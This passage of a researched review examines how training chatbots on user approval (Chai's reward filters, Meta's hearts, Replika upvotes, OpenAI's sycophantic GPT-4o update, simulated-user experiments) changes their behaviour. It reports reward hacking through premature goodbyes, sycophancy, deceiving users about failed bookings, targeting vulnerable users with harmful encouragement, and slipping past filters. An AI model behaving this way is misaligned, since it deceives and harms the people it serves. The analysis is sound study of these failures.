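| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

All of these figures are relative to the control group. If 10 in 100 newcomers had stayed without the filter, a rise of 30.3% would mean about 13 stayed with it, but Irvine and colleagues do not publish the actual share. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way, so the difference between 24.7% and 30.3% could be chance.

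Of the three versions, the one whose reward model predicted continuation did best on conversation length and retries but worst on retention, so a company that looked only at those two short-term measures would have picked the version that kept the fewest users. One possible reason for the low retention is that some replies keep a chat going without making users want to come back. That would fit Pang and colleagues' finding that selecting replies by whether users write back favours controversial ones.

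Novelty is unlikely to explain the retention gains. Gains that come from a change being new fade, but these grew over the thirty days, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days.

The filter lengthened conversations more when the company trained it on more pooled user reactions. In the short tests, each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, while making the reward model ten times larger added only 5. The filter also worked with a different chatbot, and it affected conversation length more than the choice of chatbot did. Switching from Chai's model to Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J, lengthened conversations by 16.7%, while using the filter with either one added about 37 percentage points.

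Drawing more candidates also made conversations longer, by 6.9% with eight candidates and 13.6% with 16, compared with four. But each extra candidate takes computing time, and delays shorten conversations, so the researchers stayed with four. When they deliberately added one second of waiting, conversations became 3% shorter, and with two seconds they became 6% shorter.

The paper is an unfinished draft that still has "X%" where some results should be. Filtering would probably help a stronger model less, because a six-billion-parameter model writes many poor replies that a filter can catch. But the basic result doesn't depend on the exact figures. People who had never voted got different replies because of other users' reactions, and this changed how many of them stayed.

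### Why behaviour beat star ratings

Chai's app asked for a rating on 5% of replies. Of the ratings users gave, 84.3% were four stars, 10.8% three, 3.1% two and 1.6% one. Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model to predict four-star ratings. Conversations were 1.24% longer with this model (± 2.47 points), so it may have had no effect. They were 9.8% longer with a model trained to predict ratings of at least three stars, and 8.7% longer with one trained to predict at least two.

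Counting three stars as a success probably worked much better than requiring four because it changed which replies counted as failures. If only four stars count as success, 70% of the failures are three-star replies, which their readers presumably liked well enough. The reward model then learns mainly to tell four-star replies from three-star ones, and that difference may depend more on how generous the rater is than on the reply. If three stars also count as success, the failures are all replies that somebody disliked. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than favouring the top-rated ones. The lopsided ratings are a less likely explanation. A label that is nearly always positive carries little information, but about 95% of ratings had at least three stars, so the label that worked better was also the more lopsided one.

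Reward models trained on user behaviour lengthened conversations more than even the best model trained on star ratings. The model that predicted both that the user would continue and that they would not retry, meaning ask for another version of the reply, lengthened conversations by 16.8% in the thirty-day test. A model trained on 12 million examples to predict only continuation lengthened them by 51% in a short test. Behaviour probably did better partly because it provides more data. In a blog post about the same work, Chai reports serving more than 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of them, edited 3% and rated 1%, which makes about 14 million retries and 700,000 ratings a day. If the app requested ratings for about 5% of replies during the same period, users ignored about four requests in five.

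The comparison also favours behaviour because its measure, conversation length, is itself behaviour and very close to what the continuation label records. Irvine and colleagues give no retention figures for the star-rating models, which might have done better on retention, as the retry model did. Behaviour is also a less reliable guide to how good an answer is. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two public collections of chatbot conversations for signs of approval and disapproval in users' follow-up messages. Training on the content of that feedback improved a model's answers to short questions written by researchers, but not to longer, more complex ones.

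### What Chai has done since

In 2023, Irvine and colleagues hoped to build what they called a data fly-wheel, in which the company would keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations. In their experiments, they used reward models trained on past reactions and did not test what happens when users' reactions to the filtered replies become the next training data.

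Chai has since published a timeline of changes to its app that looks a lot like the plan in action:

| Date | Change | Effect that Chai reports |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Tuned the chatbot to make users less likely to end a session | No figure |
| June 2023 | Trained a larger reward model on 100 million signals | No figure |
| December 2023 | Chose among eight candidate replies instead of four | No figure |
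| March 2024 | Tuned the chatbot on users' preferences | Engagement +20% |
| March 2025 | Switched to a newer tuning method | Engagement +15% |
| December 2025 | Moved to a model with 235 billion parameters | Screen time and revenue +25% |

Chai makes these claims about its own product in a timeline of its fundraising and growth, and gives no group sizes, margins or descriptions of the tests. It adds that the preference tuning of March 2024 worked well with the existing reward model, but does not describe how it collected the preferences. If they came from the live app, users were judging replies that an earlier reward model had already selected, which would complete the feedback loop.

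Chai's goal has also moved further from approval. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), a follow-up paper from Chai, measures engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. Chai says in its timeline that research it began in November 2025 aims to increase "user revenue and screentime." On its news page, Chai now reports, again without figures, that tuning with ten times as much computing power brings continuous improvement.

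Since November 2023, Chai has combined several language models trained on different targets, a method it calls blending. This may also work against convergence. If each target favours a different style, a blend should keep more variety than one model tuned on a single score. Chai introduced blending to keep users, though, and advertises a 30% improvement in retention as the result.

### Hearts on Meta AI

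Meta's experiment used preference tuning instead of a filter and relied on a much rarer signal. Meta AI gets about 1,000 hearts per million replies, whereas Chai got about 200,000 retries per million. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to come back. Each increase of ten percentage points in hearts on a person's first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-ups. These are correlations, and people who already like the assistant are probably more likely both to give hearts and to return.

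They trained a reward model on a million examples, adding replies with hearts until these made up 10% of the data. Given one new reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely put a heart on a refusal.

The reward model was very good at predicting which versions of the assistant would get more hearts. Han and colleagues had ten versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each version's average score with the change in hearts when real users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. But none of the ten had been tuned on hearts. A score that predicts hearts well for ordinary versions can still fail once engineers train a chatbot to raise it, because training can produce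 replies that score well for the wrong reasons.

For the main test, the engineers tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model in the same way, except for the weight they gave to predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. Live users gave 9.7% more hearts to the version with a weight of 0.1 than to the version with no weight on hearts. They gave 28% more to the version with a weight of 0.3, or about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000.

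The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval of under 1% to about 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one enthusiastic user can give many hearts. The larger gain is much harder to dismiss, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

The tone changed most. The tuned versions were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their replies stayed within 2% of the original length. When a user expressed gratitude, the original version wished them a wonderful rest of the day. A tuned version wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity" and told them to keep smiling. When another user was having a bad day, the original asked what was on their mind. The tuned version left out that question, added that tough times are temporary, and offered a list of resources.

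Han and colleagues also sorted the prompts by use. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. The tuning therefore had the most effect on emotional conversations, where hearts had also been common in the training data. A companion platform has few other uses to balance these, so the same method might change its replies more than a general assistant's, although Meta did not test that.

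### Goodbyes, and balancing several rewards

People often put a heart on the last message of a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one, so the tuned assistant began to say goodbye more often, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" It told one user who had only greeted it that it had been nice chatting, and it said farewell to another each time they typed gibberish. Both tuned versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

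This is reward hacking, and it may have inflated the headline result. Suppose that conversations run to ten replies and one conversation in a hundred ends with a heart, a rate of 0.1% per reply. If the chatbot ends conversations after eight replies and still gets one heart per hundred conversations, the rate rises to 0.125%, a 25% gain with no additional satisfied users. Han and colleagues do not report how long conversations lasted with each version, so their figures can't rule this out. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes a related problem with live tests, in which a model scores better by leading users to send prompts that it handles well. An assistant that encourages affectionate small talk could collect more hearts that way without answering any particular message better.

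Han and colleagues tried to limit these side effects by tuning on three rewards at once. Separate reward models scored helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Every version used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
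| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

They describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages of such a score tell us little because it has no natural zero. Only differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores follow the usual formula for comparing two replies, the original model's reply would beat the lightly tuned version's about 52% of the time and the most heavily tuned version's about 56% of the time. The loss is real but moderate, and the scores came from another reward model, not from users.

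The lower weight prevented the most absurd behaviour, repeated goodbyes, which the researchers saw only at 0.3. It did less to limit goodbyes overall. The lightly tuned version showed about a third of the gain in hearts but more than 60% of the increase in goodbyes.

A weighted sum determines how much helpfulness a reply can lose in exchange for a higher heart score and still raise its total. Suppose a premature goodbye lowers a reply's helpfulness score by 0.2 points and raises its heart score by one point. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on hearts, the total falls by 0.04, so training discourages the goodbye. If the weight on hearts is 0.3 instead, the total rises by 0.16, so training encourages it. The same happens at any heart weight above 0.14, and engineers can't know in advance which trade-offs of this kind a chatbot will find.

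Meta's arrangement was looser still, because each reward model scored only the replies to its own set of prompts. A needless goodbye in reply to a prompt from the hearts set therefore lost no helpfulness points directly. The helpfulness model could discourage such goodbyes only through what the chatbot learned from other prompts. Han and colleagues suggest, but did not test, counting the heart score only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness. This should allow a farewell to someone who is leaving and block one to someone who has just said hello.

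Balancing rewards also can't correct a fault that none of them measures. A safety reward may reduce dangerous advice, and a helpfulness reward may bring back useful answers, but neither trains the chatbot to vary its tone. All three scores can be high even if thousands of people get the same cheerful reassurance, as long as each reply is safe and helpful. The tone itself can become a problem. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was too flattering.

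### Repeated rounds on Meta's AI characters

Neither Chai's 2023 tests nor Meta's heart experiment used people's reactions to the changed replies to make another round of changes. Meta did develop its AI characters over many rounds, although the main reward came from paid annotators. Nie and colleagues ran week-long A/B tests of eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven increased both the share of people who used the characters and how much they used them.

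They also compared two versions tuned from the same starting point, one on prompts from users of the latest model and the other on prompts from users of older models. Among people who used the model at all, use was 10.6% higher for the version tuned on recent prompts. Each round of tuning therefore worked better on conversations that the previous round had helped to shape, which gives a company a commercial reason to keep tuning on recent conversations.

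In the round that failed, the engineers optimized too strongly for the reward model. On users' conversations, the reward model scored version 12's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. On conversations from internal testing, that win rate was only 43.7%, and use by real users fell by 2.9%. The engineers then decided to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This limit makes the change in each round smaller, but changes in the same direction can still add up over many rounds.

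It is less clear whether they do point in the same direction. The 60/40 example assumed that people cast the same votes in every round. Nie and colleagues found that a reward model trained on annotators' comparisons up to September 2024 was right 72.5% of the time on the latest batch of that data, but only 56% to 58% of the time on three later batches, where guessing would give 50%. Either the annotators' preferences had shifted, or the chatbots had changed so much that the old preferences no longer helped to choose between their replies. In both cases, what one round rewarded poorly predicted what the next would reward, which should make runaway drift towards one style slower than the calculation suggests.

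Engineers also intervened when they noticed repetition. The characters overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", which each appeared in 3% to 4% of replies, and a program that cleaned the training data cut repetitive phrases by 60%. Emoji use jumped in versions 11 and 12, and the team reduced it by changing the annotators' guidelines and the mix of data. Mathematical models of the loop usually leave out this kind of correction by staff. But staff can correct only what they notice, and an overused phrase is easier to spot than a gradual loss of unusual opinions or jokes.

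### Variety and users' welfare

Neither Irvine and colleagues nor Han and colleagues report a measure of how varied the replies were. Nie and colleagues tracked stock phrases and formulaic replies, but these capture only part of variety, because a chatbot can avoid every listed phrase and still give everyone the same advice in different words.

The published changes in tone can't fill this gap, because a style can become more common without making replies more alike, as in the compliment example. Between the first and last versions of Meta's AI characters, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, but the chance that two random replies differ in this respect barely changed, from 50% to 48%. For goodbyes on Meta AI, that chance rose from 1.4% to 5.4%. Replies may have become more alike in other ways. Checking this would require comparing whole replies, for example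 by measuring how similar in meaning the answers to the same message are.

A live test can measure variety. *Bridging Passive and Active* (2026) reports an A/B test of a system that suggests opening questions to a chatbot's users. Its developers wanted to break a feedback loop in which the system learned only from the suggestions people tapped, so they also used what people typed on their own. They counted the different suggestions each group saw, and the new system showed 31% more. People used the app on 0.04% more days, so the added variety did not drive users away. A count of suggestions is weak evidence about the replies that follow, but Chai and Meta could have made similar counts from the logs they already kept.

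The tests also do not show whether users were better off. Someone may return to a companion app after a month because it comforts them or because they find it hard to stop, and both count equally towards retention. The tests included no questions about loneliness, mood, sleep or time with friends. For Chai's main short-term measure, Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations with at most 100 messages, because a few very long ones made the average unstable. On one day in October 2022, 1.2% of more than 500,000 conversations had over 500 messages. If the filter made such conversations more common, the published figures for conversation length would not show it.

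## What companies have said about training on user votes

Companies have also used blog posts, interviews and privacy policies to describe what they do with users' votes. These statements are the main evidence on Replika and ChatGPT, whose owners have published no tests as detailed as Chai's or Meta's. The companies know their own systems, but they have products to defend, and outsiders can rarely check their claims. Their descriptions of what engineers did are generally more reliable than their explanations of why a chatbot changed, and their admissions of damaging mistakes deserve more trust than their claims of success.

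### Replika's upvotes

Replika's engineers were already training on votes by 2021, according to *Как мы отказались от OpenAI API* ("How we gave up the OpenAI API"), slides for a talk by one of them, Denis Fedorenko. The company had been paying to use GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and wanted a smaller model of its own. It measured success by the share of votes that were upvotes. The engineers first trained GPT-2, an older open model, on conversations from Twitter. They then trained it on upvoted replies that GPT-3 had given Replika's users, so votes on one model's replies shaped another model. Fedorenko reports that the new model surpassed GPT-3 in quality, but his main evidence is a higher share of upvotes, which the training was designed to raise.

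Training on upvoted replies favours each style in proportion to how often users upvote it. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies agree with the user, and users upvote 90% of these and 70% of the rest. If users vote on both kinds equally often, agreeing replies make up 0.45/(0.45 + 0.35), or 56%, of those upvoted. A model that matches this mix exactly will agree 56% of the time. If the company repeats this with each new model and voting habits stay the same, agreement reaches 78% after five rounds and 93% after ten. The 90% and 70% are invented, but their average of 80% is realistic, since the upvote shares in Fedorenko's later charts run from 75% to 85%.

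Replika also generated ten candidate replies to each request, at about 200 requests a second. Fedorenko does not explain how the app chose among the ten. If it chose by predicted upvotes, this best-of-N selection would have added to the effect of the training.

Replika later acknowledged that training on votes can make its language model favour "likability over accuracy". In a post titled *Creating a safe Replika experience*, the company confirms that it uses votes to tune the model. It warns that when users upvote replies that agree with them, the model may start to agree too much, even with controversial statements that people make in anger, out of curiosity or to manipulate it. The post is undated, but it mentions ChatGPT, so it can't be older than November 2022. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists it among the safety links that Replika provided.

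Replika presents user votes as a possible cause of offensive replies but gives no figures. Another cause it mentions is that the model is designed to align with whoever is talking to it. The company admits, for example, that when someone types "I'm not good enough", Replika may agree instead of offering comfort. It says this happens because the model takes words at face value, so votes may not be involved. Blaming votes also suits the company, because it makes users partly responsible for offensive replies.

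Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, gave a more specific example in a February 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*. The host had noticed that Replika's messages were very brief. Kuyda said this was mostly the result of training on users' feedback "a little bit too much", because users liked "shorter, sweeter messages". She was announcing larger models that would write longer messages, so she had little to lose by admitting this. Still, the head of a companion platform was saying directly that users' approval had changed how its chatbot talked. She also said that Replika had a "great data flywheel" and could use its users' feedback to create a loop of constant improvement. On Meta's AI characters, thumbs-ups favoured wordy answers, so the style that votes reward seems to differ between apps.

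### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described one episode in much more detail. In spring 2025, ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-4o, which the company had updated several times since releasing it in May 2024. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that engineers usually test many small changes separately, combine them in one model, and then evaluate the result. In the last stage of training, the company balances several rewards, as Meta did, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

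OpenAI's April update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to memory and more recent training data. Automated tests of the combined model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who try out each new model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy, and some worried more about tone. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The company launched the update because of the users' reactions, despite the testers' concerns.

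| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about a day |
| Tuesday 29 April | Published a short explanation |
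| Friday 2 May | Published the longer account |

OpenAI said the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions. Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "too sycophantic and annoying".

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the product, so a model that has learned to win votes through flattery will tend to do well on them. The experts' impressions did not depend on votes, which is a good reason to give those impressions weight even when they are vague.

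The test group liked a model that drew many complaints within days, possibly because a single flattering reply is pleasant, while constant flattery becomes irritating or starts to look insincere. A vote records a reaction to one reply and can easily miss this pattern. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company withdrew the update before it could train another version on votes for the flattering replies, so the episode shows at most one round of the feedback loop.

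### How far votes were to blame

Many summaries of the episode blame votes alone. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes to OpenAI the view that thumbs-up signals had too much influence on training. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* likewise blames overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. This version probably comes from OpenAI's short explanation of 29 April, which mentioned the thumbs buttons shortly before saying that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

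In its later account, OpenAI believes that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed. Users' votes in particular probably amplified the shift, it says, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. OpenAI has also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

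This could happen if, for example, the main reward took 0.25 points off a flattering reply and three changes each added 0.1. A flattering reply would still lose points with one or two of the changes, but with all three it would gain 0.05, so training would encourage flattery. Leaving out the votes or either of the other changes would prevent the problem, and testing each change on its own would not reveal it.

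OpenAI did not report comparing the update with a version trained without user votes, so its account doesn't show how much the votes contributed. The company calls its diagnosis an early assessment. Meta's test with hearts did make this kind of comparison, so it is better evidence that approval can change a chatbot's tone. OpenAI's admission that it launched the update despite its testers' doubts is easier to believe than its technical diagnosis, since the company had little to gain by admitting it.

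OpenAI's two posts also leave it unclear how long the company had been training on votes. In his own *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using votes this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for a couple of years. But on 29 April OpenAI had described learning from votes as part of how it normally shapes its models. Both accounts could be true if the company had previously used votes less directly, for example to decide which version to release. If so, users' approval was influencing ChatGPT before anyone noticed a problem.

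### What changed after the rollback

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, would give more weight to testing by hand, and would in some cases let volunteers try a model before release. Volunteers could catch problems that staff miss, but people who sign up to test a chatbot early may be unusually enthusiastic about it, much like the users who vote most often.

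OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, but neither of its posts promises to stop using votes as a reward. The change should help if users tire of flattery after a week or two. It would help less if the company judged satisfaction by retention alone, because users may also return out of habit.

OpenAI also planned to let users choose among several default personalities and give feedback that would directly change their own conversations. It acknowledged that one default could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. A choice of personalities would protect minority tastes better if the company tuned each one only on the votes of the people who chose it.

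A chatbot's manner is harder for a company to change once users become attached to it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested. The company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. Kuyda had already described similar reactions at Replika in *Replika is building your next friend*, a late 2024 episode of the podcast Pioneers of AI. She said that after a large overnight upgrade, users felt they had lost their partner, even if the new model was smarter. Replika responded by letting people return to earlier versions.

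Keeping old versions available weakens the feedback loop between users. Someone who stays with last year's model doesn't get the changes that other people's votes have produced since. The protests are also feedback, and they come mainly from the people most attached to the old model's manner, because users who disliked it had no reason to campaign for its return.

### Current policies on chats and ratings

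Replika's public statements on training are hard to reconcile. On Pioneers of AI, Kuyda said that the company did not train its models on conversations in the app but constantly updated them in response to users' feedback. Replika's *Privacy Policy* now allows the company to use user feedback and "small portions" of messages, once anonymised, to train its safety algorithms and "enhance chatbot performance". The company may have changed its practice since the interview, or Kuyda may not have counted the use of small anonymised extracts as training on conversations. The policy would permit either a small adjustment to a safety filter or regular tuning on upvotes.

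The policy also says that outside companies provide some of the models that write Replika's messages, and that their contracts forbid them to train on Replika's conversations. Users' votes on a reply from one of these models can therefore influence Replika's own models, its filters or the instructions it sends with each request, but they shouldn't change the outside company's model. Any effect on other people should then stay within Replika rather than spread to other apps that use the same supplier.

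*Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a December 2025 version of Facebook's privacy policy that covers users' prompts to Meta's AI, the replies they receive and the feedback they give. The article focuses on personalisation and advertising, so the papers by Meta's own researchers are better evidence that feedback also changes the shared models.

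The evidence that Character.AI, a large companion platform, trains on user votes is weaker. Terms.Law (2026), a legal information site, concludes from an automated assessment of the company's policy that the company is allowed to train models on messages. Even if that's correct, it doesn't show that the company rewards replies users liked. The company could use the messages to teach a model how people write, or to detect abuse.

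### Agreeing with everyone is not the same as telling everyone the same thing

The GPT-4o update reached users worldwide in two days and shifted the chatbot's manner in the same direction for all of them. Replika's short messages were a similar change on a smaller scale. Both companies say that user approval contributed. But a chatbot can adopt the same manner with everyone and still tell them very different things.

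Suppose that half of ChatGPT's users think a certain policy is good and half think it is bad. If the chatbot gives everyone the same assessment, its conclusions don't vary. If it instead agrees with each user, two users picked at random get opposite conclusions half the time, so the replies become more varied in content even though their tone becomes more uniform.

The effect is different when people ask a chatbot to judge their own plans. If a frank chatbot endorses half of the business ideas it hears, two randomly chosen verdicts will differ 50% of the time. If a flattering one endorses 95%, they will differ less than 10% of the time. Agreement makes the content of these replies more alike, because nearly everyone hears that their idea is good. OpenAI has not published counts of either kind of reply from before and after the April update.

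## Training experiments with simulated users and false votes

When the GPT-4o update began to flatter people, OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers can keep training a model on approval after it has gone wrong, measure its behavior after each round, and repeat the experiment with one thing changed. Doing this to real people would be expensive and hard to justify, so another language model usually plays the users. Simulated approval limits what these experiments can show about real platforms.

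### Rewarding a chatbot with simulated thumbs-ups

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots in four simulated settings. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been safety-trained. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations.

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned to do |
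|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit, such as drinking or gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking help | A request for a booking, which fails because of an error | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on an action | Doubts about trying something harmful for the first time | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

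In each round of training, the chatbot answered a batch of 160 conversations, and the model playing the users rated the replies from 1 to 10. The ten highest-rated replies counted as thumbs-ups and the ten lowest-rated as thumbs-downs. Preference tuning then made replies like the top ten more likely and replies like the bottom ten less likely, and the tuned chatbot answered the next batch. The simulated users were therefore rating replies that their earlier ratings had helped produce. Chai's 2023 tests and Meta's heart experiment did not include this feedback.

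Before training, the chatbot behaved well apart from some of the advice conversations and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem asked whether she could take medicine from work and sell it. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and told her she was only borrowing. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

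Some of the settings nearly guarantee this result. In the advice setting, simulated users who did the harmful thing always had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic. In the therapy setting, every user initially wanted approval for the habit. These tests show what a chatbot learns if users reward harm, but they don't measure how many users do. The booking result needs a weaker assumption, because users couldn't see that the booking had failed, so even a sensible person might have approved of the lie.

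### Different treatment for susceptible users

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward sound advice. The rest were "gameable", the paper's term for users whose approval a chatbot could win by harmful means. The chatbot also received notes about each user, with hints that the gameable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and descriptions of the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while still giving nearly everyone else proper advice.

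Susceptible users can affect what a chatbot learns even if they make up only 2% of users, provided the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose that encouraging a bad habit raises a susceptible user's rating by three points and lowers anyone else's by three. If the chatbot can't tell users apart, encouraging everyone changes the average rating by 0.02 × 3 − 0.98 × 3, or −2.88 points, so training discourages it. If the chatbot can tell them apart, encouraging only the 2% raises the average by 0.06 points. Training can still reinforce this behavior because no lower ratings from other users offset the small gain.

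The minority's taste survived here because the conversation revealed who held it, whereas in the 60/40 example it disappeared because a single score was used for all users. A chatbot that can recognise different users could therefore preserve harmless variety, such as a liking for dry humour, but it could also use that ability to exploit people.

The chatbot can also learn to target susceptible users from clues unrelated to gullibility. In another test, the notes said that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from the notes about gullibility, possibly because a description of a gullible person makes a safety-trained model more careful. When the opening messages were identical and no notes distinguished the users, the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it was dealing with. It then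 behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and in 20% of those with other users, so targeting can also harm people who would never have rewarded the behaviour. Half of the users in that test were susceptible, and Williams and colleagues expect the rates to depend on that proportion.

Such a chatbot makes replies slightly more varied across the population. If no users received encouragement before training and 2% receive it afterwards, the chance that two random users are treated differently rises from zero to about 4%. Within the susceptible group, however, everyone now gets the same bad advice. Because the difference comes from pooled votes rather than personalisation, a newcomer who has never voted can get the harmful treatment just by resembling people who rewarded it.

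Companion platforms often store notes about their users, and these notes could supply the necessary clues. Williams and colleagues observe that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do very harmful things happened on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. They did not examine those companies' models, so this pattern is a reason to investigate, not evidence that the training caused the harm.

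### Which safeguards helped

Williams and colleagues mixed examples from two publicly available safety data sets into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of the training data. The added data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so a company relying on those tests could have concluded that the problem was solved.

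They also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a written set of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and also tried using the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline replies that passed.

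In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The chatbot instead learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel, citing the weather, for example. This still avoided admitting the error but is harder to recognise as deception. The filter missed much of it, even though its instructions said that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

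Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also detected little. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Test questions seldom contain the clues that set off the behaviour. Even a random check of 100 real conversations would have a 13% chance of including no susceptible users (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

Asking the chatbot to reason in writing before it answered almost never made it reconsider. In a version trained with 10% susceptible users, the written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer, so it is poor evidence of intent. A more promising check is to compare replies to different kinds of users in conversations like those used for training. However, normally only the company has those conversations, and the language models that Williams and colleagues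 used as judges still missed the subtler cases.

### Later experiments with other models

In the closest follow-up so far, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found less uniform results. They adapted the therapy, advice and political settings and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half of the users susceptible and measured how much more harmfully each model treated that half.

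In the therapy setting, larger models exploited susceptible users less. The rank correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84, where −1 would mean that exploitation always fell as size rose. In the advice and political settings, larger models exploited susceptible users more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72. The advice setting resembled therapy talk but presented the chatbot as a general assistant. The chatbot had to infer a user's susceptibility from how eagerly the message sought approval. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the chatbot that it was a therapist, larger models no longer did worse. The results approached those of the therapy setting only after they also added explicit notes on vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding plain warnings and at picking up subtle hints that they can exploit.

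In the therapy setting, the protection came from safety training rather than model size. Two seven-billion-parameter models without that training exploited susceptible users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so training mostly reinforced replies their chatbots already gave fairly often. They argue that picking the best of 160 different conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, makes it easier for a rare harmful reply to enter the training data.

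Safety tests before training again predicted exploitation poorly. Of seven existing benchmarks, only one, which measures sycophancy, clearly predicted it, and only in the advice setting. Three of the Qwen models treated susceptible users the same as other users at the start, but the four-billion-parameter model later exploited susceptible users more than the two smallest Qwen models did.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran a related experiment with audiences instead of individual users. They trained two models with eight billion parameters to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between two versions, and the models learned from the majority's choice. Harmful content became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, often from a low starting level. When training also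 used the audience's comments, the share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% for one model but fell from 7.8% to 5.5% for the other.

### How well simulated users stand in for people

El and Zou also checked one result with human participants, who saw pairs of product descriptions, one from before training and one from after, and chose which would make them more likely to buy. In 925 comparisons, people chose the trained model's version 56.2% of the time, almost the same as the simulated audience's 55.9%. This supports using simulated approval in that task, but provides little evidence about whether people reward deception. Only 2.6% of the trained model's descriptions contained misleading claims, compared with 2.3% before training, so when people preferred its descriptions, it must usually have been for other reasons.

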